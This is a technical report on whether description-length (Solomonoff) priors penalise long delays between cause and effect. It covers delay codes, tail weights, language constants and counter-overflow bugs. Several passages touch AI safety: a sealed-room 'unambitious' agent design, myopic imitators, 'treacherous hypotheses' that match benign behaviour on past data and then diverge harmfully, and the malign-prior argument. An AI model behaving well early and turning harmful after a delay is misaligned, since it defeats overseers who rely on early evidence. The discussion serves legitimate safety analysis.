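# How cheaply description-length priors encode long delays between cause and effect

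## What does it mean for a prior to favour short delays?

A description-length prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, giving less weight to those that take more bits to write down. A hypothesis whose shortest description is n bits long gets a weight of about 2^−n. Such priors are a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Theorists use them as an ideal of inductive reasoning and, more recently, as a possible part of an explanation of how neural networks learn. This report is about whether such a prior makes long gaps between a cause and its effect improbable.

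The task is to predict a sequence. Each time step adds a symbol to a record, and the predictor assigns probabilities to the next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference can take this form, including predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven.

### Hypotheses as programs

In this setting, a hypothesis is a computer program that generates observations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives two toy examples in Python. One program prints zeros forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and it takes six lines because it needs a counter, a limit for the counter and a second print command. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data equally well, so any preference between them must come from the prior.

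A description-length prior favours short delays by giving more weight to shorter programs. Suppose that a machine reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a given program of n bits is 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the program's weight because one more toss has to fall the right way. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so that these chances add up to no more than 1. For example, a language with just the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meets this condition, and its weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

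The prefix Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x. A hypothesis h can also be written as a string, so it has a complexity K(h), and its prior weight is 2^−K(h). Suppose the only two hypotheses are "all zeros", with a complexity of 20 bits, and "ten zeros, then ones", with a complexity of 26. The six extra bits make the first hypothesis 2^6 = 64 times as probable as the second. After ten zeros, the probability that the next symbol is a one is then 1/65, or about 1.5 per cent.

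In practice very many hypotheses fit any record, and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to keep all of them. The Solomonoff prior, M, is the description-length prior over all programs, used to predict the next symbol of a sequence. It gives a record x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p and the sum runs over every program whose output begins with x. (If a program already produces x, longer programs that merely add bits to it do not count again.) The probability that a one comes next is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs which print a one at that point. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the idea to two old maxims that pull against each other: Epicurus held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham that one should discard all but the simplest. M keeps them all and weights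 the simple ones more.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes the same approach as a mixture. Each hypothesis ν about the process behind the record assigns the record some probability ν(x), and the forecaster averages these probabilities with weights based on K(ν). The forecaster then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that gave the observed symbols low probability loses weight relative to hypotheses that gave them higher probability, and two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far keep the same ratio of weights.

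One can weight a hypothesis by its shortest program, or by the total chance that random bits spell out any program for it. The second method also gives more weight to hypotheses with many equivalent descriptions. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses the second method and concludes that it differs meaningfully from the first. The dispute about delays concerns description length, so the relevant weight is 2^−K. No computer can calculate K or M exactly, and both serve as theoretical standards.

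### The constant that depends on the language

K(x) depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for prime numbers gives the sequence of primes a very short program, and a language without one does not. The invariance theorem limits the damage: for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The idea of the proof is to put an interpreter for V in front of a program written for V, so that the program runs on U. The interpreter has the same length for every program. Results about Kolmogorov complexity therefore hold up to an additive constant c, and the corresponding weights up to a factor of 2^c.

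Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that this constant can matter. The difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed languages shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but for any given sequence, one can choose two languages that make its complexities differ by as much as one likes. With a 100-bit interpreter, the weights of the same hypothesis can already differ by a factor of 2^100, roughly 10^30.

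The choice of language is a real difficulty for delayed effects. Neth points out that some universal languages make "zeros, then ones" simpler than "all zeros", because simplicity depends on which operations the language treats as basic. He calls such a language "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour *grue*, which describes emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. A forecaster who uses a gruesome language expects emeralds observed later to be blue. Defenders of M answer that forecasters with different languages converge as data accumulate, but Neth thinks this fails for the approximations a computer could run. Even where forecasters do converge, this helps little with a late change, because they have to judge the chance of the change before it happens.

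Some statements about delay hold in every language. For the family of hypotheses "zeros until step d, then ones", one for each d, switching languages changes the complexity of each member by at most c, and c is the same for d = 10 as for d = 10 billion. So it makes little sense to ask whether ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than zeros throughout without specifying a language. It is better to ask how fast the complexity can grow with d, because the answer is the same in every language once d is large enough for the growth to exceed c.

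### Three kinds of delayed effect

The delay, d, is the number of time steps from a cause, or from the start of the record, to the effect. There are three kinds of delayed effect, and each requires something different of a program.

A *one-off change* is a process that follows one rule until step d and another rule after that. In his introduction, Hutter asks how likely the sun is not to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for 5,000 years. The hypothesis that it rises until today and never again describes a one-off change with a delay of about 1.8 million days. Neth's six-line program is another example, with a delay of ten steps.

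In a *recurring lag*, what happens at each step t affects what happens at step t + d. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, every turn of the tap changes the temperature at the shower head some seconds later, for as long as the water runs. A program that models the shower must contain the length of the lag and, while it runs, store the turns that have not yet taken effect.

A *condition-triggered change* happens when the world reaches a certain state, not at a date written into the hypothesis. For example, an electric kettle switches off when the water boils. That may take one minute or five, depending on how full the kettle is, but a description of the kettle includes only the boiling point.

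### Short-range dependence, and the claim that simplicity favours it

To ask whether a prior favours short delays, we need a property that a process can have or lack, and information theory provides a way to measure it. *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (2016) counts the bits in the past that improve a forecast of the future. It encodes the future twice, first in a code suited to what we expected before looking at the past, then in a code suited to what we expect after looking. The first length minus the second, averaged over all possible records, is the *mutual information* between past and future.

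A process has *short-range dependence* if the present carries almost no information about the distant future beyond what the near future already shows. In symbols, with X_t for the observation at step t and I for mutual information,

I(X_t ; X_{t+d} | X_{t+1}, …, X_{t+k}) ≈ 0 whenever d is much larger than k.

The bar means "given", so the formula means that once one knows the k steps after step t, also learning what happened at step t adds almost no information about step t + d. The shower fails this test if k is shorter than the lag, because turning the tap has no effect at the shower head for several seconds and then has a large one.

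*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) uses the term more loosely when discussing hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state moves at random from step to step and produces the observations. It calls dependence short-range if the model "mixes" quickly, meaning that the starting state soon stops affecting the probabilities of later states, and long-range if the model mixes slowly or never. A coin tossed once and then left on the table has long-range dependence in this sense, because its face today perfectly predicts its face in a year. Under the definition above, its dependence is short-range, because looking at the coin tomorrow shows everything that looking at it today did. The stricter definition is the one that matters to people who judge by early results, because they worry about consequences that do not show up early.

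The claim under test is that simplicity favours short-range dependence. The argument is that if the next state of the world depends only on the present one, a program needs a single rule. If an effect comes late, the program also needs something else, such as a date, a counter or a second rule to switch to. This takes more bits, and the prior gives longer programs less weight. So on this argument, before seeing any data, we should expect effects to follow soon after their causes.

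A related hope in the philosophical literature is that "all emeralds are green" beats "all emeralds are grue" because it is simpler. Neth, who cites Vallinder (2012) for a similar line of thought, rejects this hope because simplicity depends on the language used. The argument also covers only a one-off change, and it compares only one delayed hypothesis with one undelayed rival. To be useful, the claim about short-range dependence must be stronger. All the long delays together must have so little weight that a careful person could ignore them. Showing that each delayed hypothesis weighs less than its undelayed counterpart does not establish this, because there are a great many possible delays and their weights add up.

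Anyone who relies on short-term feedback to judge a system whose effects may come later has reason to hope that the prior favours short delays. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies a commercial version of the problem, inspired in part by decisions at the music service Spotify, in which a company must choose among actions whose full reward it learns only after a long wait. In the paper's simulation, each decision has 25 outcomes, the first visible at once and the last 24 steps later, and the reward is the average of all 25. Any two of an action's average outcomes have a correlation of α², where α is a parameter from 0 up to but not including 1. At α = 0 the early averages carry no information about the late ones, and early feedback becomes more informative as α rises. The researcher sets α by hand in a simulation, but with a real product one can estimate the link between early and late outcomes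 from past cases whose full results are known. For a new kind of system there may be no such cases, and a prior that favoured short-range dependence would then offer a reason to trust early signs anyway.

A predictor can have low average error and still miss long-range structure altogether, so good early results do not by themselves show that it has learned that structure. *Prediction with a Short Memory* proves that a predictor can be accurate on average using only a short window of recent observations, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of hidden states. This holds whether the model generating the observations mixes quickly or never. The paper gives the example of *Sunspring*, a short film with a script by a neural network, in which most sentences make sense but there is no overarching plot.

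Similar hopes appear in work on AI safety. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent that converses with a human operator in a sealed room and seeks reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. This is meant to remove any incentive to gain power outside the room, since events there come too late to affect the reward. It also means that if the task is to propose a research agenda, one of the paper's examples, the operator must score the agenda before anyone has tried it. *How complex are myopic imitators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies simplicity to the agent instead of the world. It examines the complexity of a "myopic" program, which pursues only near-term goals, and assumes for the sake of analysis that training picks at random among programs that perform perfectly,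 with simpler ones more likely. The post acknowledges that the path training takes might also matter.

The main reply to the claim is that specifying a delay of d steps takes only about log d bits, so even a very long delay makes a hypothesis only slightly longer. Hypotheses with long-delayed effects therefore lose little weight. These include *treacherous hypotheses*, which match the benign hypothesis on all data so far but later diverge from it in harmful ways.

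Mark Xu observes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the Solomonoff prior takes account of a program's size but not its running time. A program that repeats a step one million times can therefore count as simpler than one that repeats it 873,512 times, because one million is easier to specify. Xu is discussing the length of computations, but the point also applies to a program that waits.

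## How many bits does it take to specify a delay?

A program that waits needs a counter and a number to count up to. The pseudocode below describes a one-off change. Rule A is what the process does before the change, rule B is what it does afterwards, and d is the delay.

```
t = 0
repeat forever:
    t = t + 1
    if t <= d:
        print the next symbol by rule A
    else:
        print the next symbol by rule B
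```

If rule A is "print 0", rule B is "print 1" and d is 10, this does the same job as Neth's six-line Python program. To turn the delay of ten steps into one of ten billion, a programmer replaces the 10 in the comparison with 10000000000 and leaves everything else alone. The length of the program is therefore

c + (the number of bits used to write d),

where c covers the loop, the counter, the comparison and the two rules. If the rules are complicated, c may be very large, but it does not depend on d.

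A recurring lag needs a different program, which keeps a list of past symbols and looks back along it.

```
past = an empty list
repeat forever:
    if past has fewer than d entries:
        old = 0
    else:
        old = the entry d places from the end of past
    new = the symbol that rule C gives for old
    print new, and add it to the end of past
```

The number d appears twice here, but a program can store it once under a name and refer to the name. So the length is again a constant plus the bits for d. The list grows long when d is large, and both programs run for d steps before the delay shows, but neither memory nor running time adds to the length of a program. (Some other priors do take them into account, as a later section explains.)

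In both cases, then, the cost of a longer delay is just the cost of writing a larger number.

### Writing a number so that it ends

In binary, a number d has about log2 d digits. One million, for example, is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits. A self-delimiting program that contains these digits also needs extra bits to mark where they end. The program is a single string of zeros and ones, with other instructions after the number, and a machine reading it from left to right could not otherwise determine where the number stops.

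The crudest method is unary notation, which writes d as d − 1 zeros followed by a one to mark the end, using d bits in total. If this were the shortest way to write a number, the claim that simplicity favours short delays would be right. Each additional step of delay would halve the weight of the hypothesis, and a delay of 1,000 steps would have a weight of around 2^−1000.

Much shorter codes exist. The information theorist Peter Elias described two of them in 1975. His *gamma code* uses unary only for the length of the number. It writes one zero for every binary digit after the first, and then the number itself in binary. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 00101. A machine reads zeros until it meets the first one, finds that there were two, and knows that two more digits follow that one. In general the gamma code takes

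2⌊log2 d⌋ + 1 bits,

where the brackets mean "rounded down". For one million, the rounded logarithm is 19, so the code consists of 19 zeros and 20 binary digits, or 39 bits.

Nearly half of those bits are zeros that only give the length. The *delta code* saves most of them by writing the length in gamma code instead of unary. For one million the steps are as follows:

1. The number has 20 binary digits, and 20 in binary is 10100.
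2. The gamma code for 20 is therefore 000010100, which takes 9 bits.
3. The first digit of any binary number is a one, so the code can leave it out. The other 19 digits of the million follow.

The total is 9 + 19 = 28 bits. The delta code is longer than the gamma code for some small numbers (2 takes four bits in delta and three in gamma), but it is always shorter from 32 onwards.

If one step is one second, the codes take the following numbers of bits. The second column is also the number of bits unary notation would take.

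| Delay | Steps | Binary digits | Gamma code, bits | Delta code, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 60 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| One hour | 3,600 | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| One day | 86,400 | 17 | 33 | 25 |
| 11.6 days | 1,000,000 | 20 | 39 | 28 |
| Ten years | 315,360,000 | 29 | 57 | 37 |
| A century | 3,153,600,000 | 32 | 63 | 42 |
| Age of the universe | about 4.4 × 10^17 | 59 | 117 | 69 |

Lengthening a delay from a day to ten years adds 12 bits in delta code. The hypothesis becomes 2^12 = 4,096 times less probable, for a delay 3,650 times as long. As a rule of thumb, the weight of a single delay falls in inverse proportion to its length, or a little faster. The next section covers the combined weight of all the long delays.

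The choice of time step has little effect on the number of bits. Counting in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies every delay by 1,000, which adds about ten bits to each, plus a bit or two to encode the number's greater length.

### Upper and lower bounds

A decoder for the delta code is a fixed program that works for every d. Putting it in front of the code for d gives a program that outputs d, so K(d) is at most the length of the delta code plus a constant. Hutter states the resulting bound as

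K(d) ≤ log2 d + 2 log2 log d + constant.

The first term is for the digits and the second is for the length of the number. With base-2 logarithms, they come to about 19.9 and 8.6 bits for one million. A code that also compressed the length of the length could shrink the second term further, but only slightly for numbers of this size.

The same bound applies to the hypotheses, because the complexity of "zeros until step d, then ones" equals the complexity of d up to a constant. A fixed procedure can turn d into a program for the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is at most a constant more complex than d. Running any program for the hypothesis and counting the zeros recovers d, so the hypothesis is also at most a constant simpler than d.

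A cleverer code could not specify most delays in even fewer bits, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n − 1 strings shorter than n bits (one of no bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on). A number up to 2^20, or about a million, normally takes 20 bits to write in binary. At most 1,023 programs are shorter than 10 bits, and each can output at most one number. So in any language, fewer than one in a thousand of these numbers can be specified in less than half the usual 20 bits.

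Hutter derives a slightly stronger result from the fact that the weights of self-delimiting programs add up to at most 1. He shows that 2^−K(n) is at most 1/n for most n, so K(n) is at least log2 n. Here "most" means that the share of numbers up to N that satisfy the inequality tends to 1 as N grows.

So most delays take between log2 d and log2 d + 2 log2 log d + constant bits to specify. The lower bound partly supports the case for short delays, since a typical long delay does take more bits than a typical short one. But both bounds grow only logarithmically with d, so the penalty for a long delay is far smaller than the d bits of unary notation.

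### Round numbers and numbers already in use

Some very large numbers are exceptions. A program can specify 2^20 by containing the number 20 and an instruction to raise two to that power. The delta code for 20 takes 9 bits, while the code for 2^20 takes 29, so this saves 20 bits minus the length of the instruction. The saving is certain for 2^1000, which takes 16 bits plus the instruction instead of 1,019 bits.

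Numbers close to a round number also take few bits to specify, because a program can compute the round number and add a small correction. Specifying 2^20 + 5 takes the bits for 2^20 plus those for 5 and an addition. The saving disappears as the distance from the round number grows, and a typical number between 2^20 and 2^21 is no shorter to specify this way.

*Binary Lambda Calculus*, by Tromp, presents a minimal programming language in which the length of every program can be counted exactly in bits. One 55-bit program outputs 65,536 ones. That number is 2^16, or 2^(2^(2^2)), and the program builds it by applying the same operation repeatedly. The compression programs gzip and bzip2 compress the same output to 344 and 352 bits. Tromp also gives a general method for producing any number, which by his formula would take up to 168 bits for 65,536.

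There is no limit to how large a number with a short description can be. Each extra level of powers adds only a few bits, and other constructions grow even faster. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses this in an argument about programs that simulate a whole universe and print what happens at one place in it. Intelligent beings would appear late in such a universe, whereas the simplest programs start printing at time zero. The post argues that these beings could still affect the output of a simple program, because large numbers take few bits to produce, so starting at one is not much more complicated than starting at zero. It adds that a program that needs a large number, but no particular one, can use whichever is easiest to specify. It mentions the busy beaver numbers, which measure the longest that a program of a given size can run before it stops and which eventually outgrow every sequence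 that a computer can calculate.

Many hypotheses about delayed effects do not need a particular date. If any date after the end of a ten-year trial would do, the delay can be whichever number of seconds above 315 million has the shortest description. A typical number that large takes 37 bits or more, but 2^29 is also large enough, and its exponent, 29, takes 9 bits in delta code.

A number may also take fewer bits to specify because the hypothesis already contains it or one of its factors. For example, a program that describes the weather second by second, including the cycle of day and night, must contain the length of a day, 86,400 seconds, whether or not anything changes later. To specify a change after ten years, it can multiply that number by 3,650. This takes 18 bits for 3,650 in delta code, plus a few for the multiplication, while writing out 315,360,000 takes 37. If the change comes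 after exactly one day, the program only needs to refer to the number it already has.

One could put this in terms of *conditional complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs d when the machine is given some other information. K(d) is the length when it is given none. The extra length of a delayed hypothesis over its undelayed rival depends on what the rival already contains, and can be far less than K(d). It exceeds K(d) by at most a constant, since a program can always ignore the other information and produce d from scratch.

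### Counters that run out

Both exceptions occur together in a familiar engineering fault, the overflow of a digital counter. A counter with a fixed number of binary digits can count only so far. When it reaches its limit, it usually returns to zero or jumps to a negative number, and software that relies on it may fail. The delay before the failure is then a power of two, and the design already specifies the size of the counter, which fixes the power.

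In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned of such a fault in the Boeing 787. Each generator control unit contained a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would all enter this mode together, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, in any phase of flight. Laboratory testing revealed the fault. The directive ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days. It did not give the size of the counter, but 2^31 hundredths of a second is 248.55 days, which fits a common type of 32-bit counter that uses one bit for the sign. A later FAA directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), required new software.

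Personal computers had a similar problem. According to Microsoft's *Computer Hangs After 49.7 Days*, a machine running Windows 95 or Windows 98 could stop responding after running continuously for that long. The article attributes this only to "a timing algorithm" in one system file, but the interval matches a timer described in Microsoft's documentation, *timeGetTime function (timeapi.h)*. That timer counts the milliseconds since Windows started and returns to zero every 2^32 milliseconds, or about 49.71 days.

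Microsoft's *GetTickCount function (sysinfoapi.h)* recommends a 64-bit version of another timer with the same limit. The larger counter would run out after about 585 million years instead of seven weeks. In delta code, the number 32 takes 10 bits and the number 64 takes 11, so a description that gives the counter's size can delay the failure that long with one more bit.

The computer company HPE dealt with two faults of this sort in solid-state drives from its suppliers. Some models would fail and lose data after 32,768 hours of operation, which is three years, 270 days and eight hours. That is 2^15 hours, the point at which a signed 16-bit counter overflows. Other models would fail after 40,000 hours, which is a round number in decimal but not close to a power of two. HPE does not explain where either number came from, and it is hard to see how a counter overflow could produce the second.

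In the overflow cases, probably nobody wrote "fail after 248 days" into the software. A full description of the machine has to include the size of the counter anyway, and the date of the failure follows from that. These faults show that a device can work perfectly for months or years and then change abruptly, without a long description to account for it. They are not evidence that delays in nature favour powers of two, because engineers build counters from binary digits. They also do not show how common such changes are, because they are only a few cases picked for their neat numbers.

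### When the constant outweighs the delay

All the figures for the two codes leave out the fixed part of the program, including the decoder that turns a code back into a number. Tromp's language makes it possible to put a figure on this part. He proves that producing a number takes at most 139 bits more than the number's Levenshtein code, a relative of the delta code that also encodes the length of the length, and so on until nothing is left to encode. The Levenshtein code takes 8 bits for ten and 32 bits for one million. So Tromp's bound is 147 bits for a delay of ten steps and 171 bits for a delay of a million, and most of it is the fixed part in both cases. The code for d becomes as long as the fixed part only when d reaches about 2^124. In seconds, that is more than 10^19 times the age of the universe. (A cleverer program might need fewer than 139 bits, so these are upper limits.)

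For any delay of practical interest, then, the constant may well be larger than the log d term. A hypothesis with a delayed change is longer than one with no change by the bits for d, the counter, the comparison and the second rule. If the second rule is complicated, the delay may be a minor part of the difference. But a change after ten steps needs the same counter, comparison and rule as a change after a million, so a large constant makes any change less likely under the prior without favoring an early change over a late one.

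The fixed overheads do not always cancel, however. If switching languages can shift each complexity by up to c bits, it can change the gap between two delays by up to 2c. In delta code, the gap between a day and ten years is 12 bits. For comparison, one example of c is 829 bits, the length of Tromp's interpreter for the minimal language Brainfuck, written in a version of Tromp's own minimal language. Constants of that size are large enough to allow a language in which ten years takes fewer bits to specify than a day. The language would only need a short built-in name for 315,360,000, the number of seconds in ten years.

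A language could also penalise each extra step of delay steeply, but only for short delays. Suppose it writes all numbers in unary, and a decoder for the Levenshtein code takes 139 bits, as in Tromp's bound. For small delays, unary is shorter, and each further step halves the weight, as the defender of short delays would like. At d = 154 the two methods take the same number of bits, because the Levenshtein code for 154 takes 15 bits and 139 + 15 = 154. For longer delays the shortest program uses the decoder, and its length grows logarithmically with the delay. If a step is one second, the steep penalty ends after about two and a half minutes. A longer decoder would extend this period, but the decoder has a fixed length in any universal language, so the steep penalty always ends.

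Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, the program that translates one language into another. He proposes giving the forecaster existing scientific knowledge, either as an extra input or as a long record that comes before the data, so that the choice of language matters less. That knowledge would include arithmetic and efficient ways of writing numbers, so the forecaster would need few or no extra bits to specify the decoder. In the unary language, this would shorten or remove the steep stretch, leaving only the number of bits that grows logarithmically with d.

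## How much total weight do long delays receive?

A delay of one million steps takes 28 bits in delta code, so its weight is 2^−28, or about one in 268 million. A description-length prior therefore gives almost no support to a prediction that a process will change exactly one million steps from now.

The combined weight of all the long delays is what matters to people who rely on early results. This total can be substantial even though each delay's weight is tiny, because the number of other delays close to any long delay d is nearly as large as the factor by which the penalty divides d's weight.

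To add up the weights, suppose for now that delta code is the only way to write a delay. The totals are then shares among hypotheses that differ only in their delay, such as one-off changes with the same two rules. They do not measure how likely a change is to occur.

### The weight of a doubling band

A doubling band contains all delays from 2^k up to but not including 2^(k+1). There are 2^k of them, and they all have k + 1 binary digits, so they all have the same length in delta code:

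k + 2⌊log2(k + 1)⌋ + 1 bits.

Of these, k bits give the digits and the rest give their number in gamma code. Multiplying the number of delays in the band by the weight of each gives

2^k × 2^−(k + 2⌊log2(k + 1)⌋ + 1) = 2^−(2⌊log2(k + 1)⌋ + 1).

The k bits that specify the digits don't affect the band's total weight. They make each delay in the band 2^k times less probable, but the band contains 2^k delays, so the two effects cancel. Only the bits that specify the number of digits reduce the band's total weight.

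Each of the 16 doubling bands between 2^15 and 2^31 steps gets exactly 1/512 of the total weight. For example, the band that starts at 2^20 contains 2^20 delays with codes of 29 bits each, so together they weigh 2^20 × 2^−29 = 2^−9, or 1/512. The other bands, which start at 2^k for k from 15 to 30, get the same weight because the gamma code for k + 1 takes 9 bits in every case.

If one step is one second, delays between 18 and 36 hours receive as much total weight as delays between 8.5 and 17 years. The longer range contains 4,096 times as many delays, but each receives 1/4,096 as much weight.

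Delta code gives more total weight to bands of shorter delays. A delay of exactly one step gets half of the total, and delays of less than a minute together get 84 per cent. But the weight does not decline steeply once delays are already long.

### Halving the tail

The tail weight is the total weight of all delays longer than a given length. It can be calculated by grouping the bands that have equal weight. There is one band of weight 1/2, two of 1/8, four of 1/32, eight of 1/128, sixteen of 1/512, and so on. The groups total 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, each half of the one before, so each group and all later ones together weigh twice as much as the group itself. A new group starts whenever the number of digits reaches a power of two. Therefore, when N + 1 is a power of two, delays of at least 2^N steps hold 1/(N + 1) of the total weight.

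| Delays of at least | If one step is one second | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2^3 steps | 8 seconds | 1/4 |
| 2^7 steps | about 2 minutes | 1/8 |
| 2^15 steps | about 9 hours | 1/16 |
| 2^31 steps | about 68 years | 1/32 |
| 2^63 steps | about 292 billion years | 1/64 |

Each row has half the weight of the row above, and its delay is twice the square of the delay above. Going from nine hours to 68 years removes half of the tail, and removing half of what remains requires going to more than 20 times the age of the universe.

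Delays of a day or more receive 6.0 per cent of the total weight. About three-fifths of that, or 3.7 per cent of the total, goes to delays of ten years or more. Counting in milliseconds instead of seconds lowers the share for ten years or more only slightly, to 2.8 per cent.

### Comparison with a geometric distribution

In a geometric distribution, each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. (The wait for an event with a fixed chance of happening at every step also has this distribution, as a later section discusses.) Delta code gives half of its weight to a delay of one step, so its median delay is one step. Unary notation corresponds to the geometric distribution that also gives half of its weight to one step. It leaves 2^−59 of the weight for delays of a minute or more, while delta code leaves 16 per cent.

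A median of one second makes this comparison rather extreme, so we can restrict it to delays of at least nine hours. Delta code puts half of the weight of these delays beyond 68 years and a quarter beyond 292 billion years. A geometric distribution that starts at nine hours and has the same 68-year median puts a quarter of its weight beyond 136 years and less than a thousandth beyond 680 years.

The same arithmetic appears in the theory of discounting, which concerns how much weight an agent should give to later rewards. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the *effective horizon* at step k as the number of further steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. Under geometric discounting, this horizon is constant, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per step cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, however old it is. For weights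 of 1/(k ln² k), the weight remaining after step k is about 1/ln k, and the effective horizon is about k². The delta code also gives a delay d a weight of roughly 1/(d log² d), so the delay must be roughly squared to halve the remaining weight.

### Log d bits and 2 log d bits

The total weight of long delays depends greatly on the constant multiplying log d, which the phrase "about log d bits" leaves out. Gamma code takes about 2 log2 d bits. The 2^k delays in band k each have a code of 2k + 1 bits, so the band weighs 2^−(k+1), half as much as the band before it. Delays of at least 2^N steps therefore hold 2^−N of the total weight, and doubling this minimum delay halves their share.

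| Delay of at least | Tail in delta code | Tail in gamma code | Tail in unary notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 in 6 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 2^59 |
| One hour | 1 in 11 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2^3,599 |
| One day | 1 in 17 | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 2^86,399 |
| Ten years | 1 in 27 | 1 in 290 million | 1 in 2^315,359,999 |
| A century | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2.8 billion | 1 in 2^3,153,599,999 |

A prior based on gamma code would make it reasonable to ignore delays of ten years or more unless the stakes were enormous, but a prior based on delta code would not.

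A code length of exactly log2 d bits would give each delay a weight of 1/d. Every doubling band would then have about the same weight, and since there are infinitely many bands, the total would be infinite. So a prior has to use slightly more than log2 d bits on the whole, and delta code uses only slightly more. Hutter notes that most hypotheses in a numbered list get a weight roughly reciprocal to their position, as Jeffreys and Rissanen had advocated.

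Hutter has favoured different discount rates. In the 2006 paper he recommends weights of about 1/k², which decline like those of gamma code. These weights give an agent an effective horizon equal to its age, and he remarks that people aged k perhaps do not usually plan more than k years ahead. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he prefers the *universal discount*, 2^−K(k), which gives delays the same weights as a description-length prior. One of his reasons is that it can reproduce the effect of any more short-sighted discount if the rewards shrink accordingly.

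### The general result for shortest programs

A description-length prior uses the shortest program for each delay, not any particular code. No computer can add up 2^−K(d) directly, but a result in Hutter's paper on universal prediction gets around this. Suppose that a short program sorts objects into groups and gives each group a label y. Then the total weight of a group is

2^−K(y), up to a constant factor.

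Hutter proves this *grouping property* to show that the prior depends little on how one classifies observations. For example, it matters little whether an ornithologist records ravens as black or not black, or as black, white or coloured. The property also applies to delays, because a short program can sort them by number of digits. The weight of band k is therefore about 2^−K(k).

The first half of the proof shows that a band weighs at least a constant fraction of 2^−K(k). The band contains the delay 2^k, which takes at most a constant number of bits more to specify than k does, and this delay alone has that much weight.

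A band also cannot weigh much more than 2^−K(k). The bands' weights sum to at most 1, and a computer can approximate them from below by running every program and noting which numbers come out. For any weights with these two properties, there is a self-delimiting code that gives an item of weight w about −log2 w bits. (Hutter cites a textbook by Li and Vitányi for the proof.) K(k) exceeds the length of k's codeword by at most a constant, so the band's weight exceeds 2^−K(k) by at most a constant factor.

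The penalty for a whole band is therefore the number of bits needed to specify k, where k is about log2 d. The upper bound on K from the previous section, applied to k instead of d, limits this to log2 k + 2 log2 log k bits, plus a constant. In delta code, a band's weight falls roughly as 1/k². With the shortest programs it falls no faster than 1/(k log² k), up to a constant factor, so bands of sufficiently long delays receive more weight than in delta code.

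The description-length prior also spreads weight over long delays less evenly. Delta code gives every delay in a band the same weight, while the description-length prior gives the round number 2^k alone at least a fixed fraction of the band's weight, however many delays the band contains. Hutter acknowledges that M gives doom on day 2^20 a higher probability than doom on a comparable random day. He adds that we often do not know exactly when a record began, and that averaging over the possible starting dates smooths out such spikes. The averaging mostly moves weight between neighbouring dates, so it has little effect on the total for a long stretch of time.

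The constant factor deserves more suspicion. Suppose a language writes numbers in gamma code, and a program needs 20 extra bits of instructions to read delta code instead. Delta code saves at least 20 bits only for delays of 2^28 steps or more, which is 8.5 years if each step is one second. For shorter delays, the shortest programs use gamma code and the tail shrinks fast, so all delays of 8.5 years or more together receive only one part in 28 million of the total weight. Beyond 8.5 years the tail almost stops shrinking, and half of the remaining weight goes to delays longer than 4.6 billion years.

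The 3.7 per cent share for delays of ten years or more comes from delta code. Other universal languages can make this share far smaller, and a defender of short delays could fairly cite such a language. But as with the unary language in the previous section, the fast decline has to end, and Hutter's proposal to supply existing knowledge would shorten or remove that decline.

### A tail slower than any computable function

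For the delta code, it is easy to calculate the delay at which the tail shrinks to any chosen size. For example, it shrinks to 1/1,024 at 2^1,023 steps. No program can do this calculation for the weights 2^−K(d).

Suppose a program could output, for every n, a length f(n) such that all delays beyond f(n) together weigh less than 2^−n. A machine could then produce the delay f(n) + 1 from that program, the number n and an instruction to add one. The complexity of this delay is therefore at most about log2 n + 2 log2 log n bits plus a constant, and its weight is at least about 1/(n log² n). For large n, this is far more than 2^−n. This contradicts the bound on the total weight of delays beyond f(n), so no such program can exist.

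*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) studies the smallest N at which the remaining weight falls below 2^−n. Like the busy beaver numbers, this N grows faster than any computable function of n. So for any computable function that shrinks to zero, the remaining weight eventually stays above it. In the terminology of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the effective horizon of an agent with the universal discount grows faster than any computable function.

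*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) gives a short proof that no computable weights with a finite sum have a heavier tail than 2^−K(d), up to a constant factor. Each computable weight is at most a constant times the corresponding 2^−K(d), so the same bound holds for the tail sums. Some computable weights have tails as heavy as that of 2^−K(d). An algorithm can calculate each of these weights, but none can calculate how far to go before the rest add up to less than a given amount.

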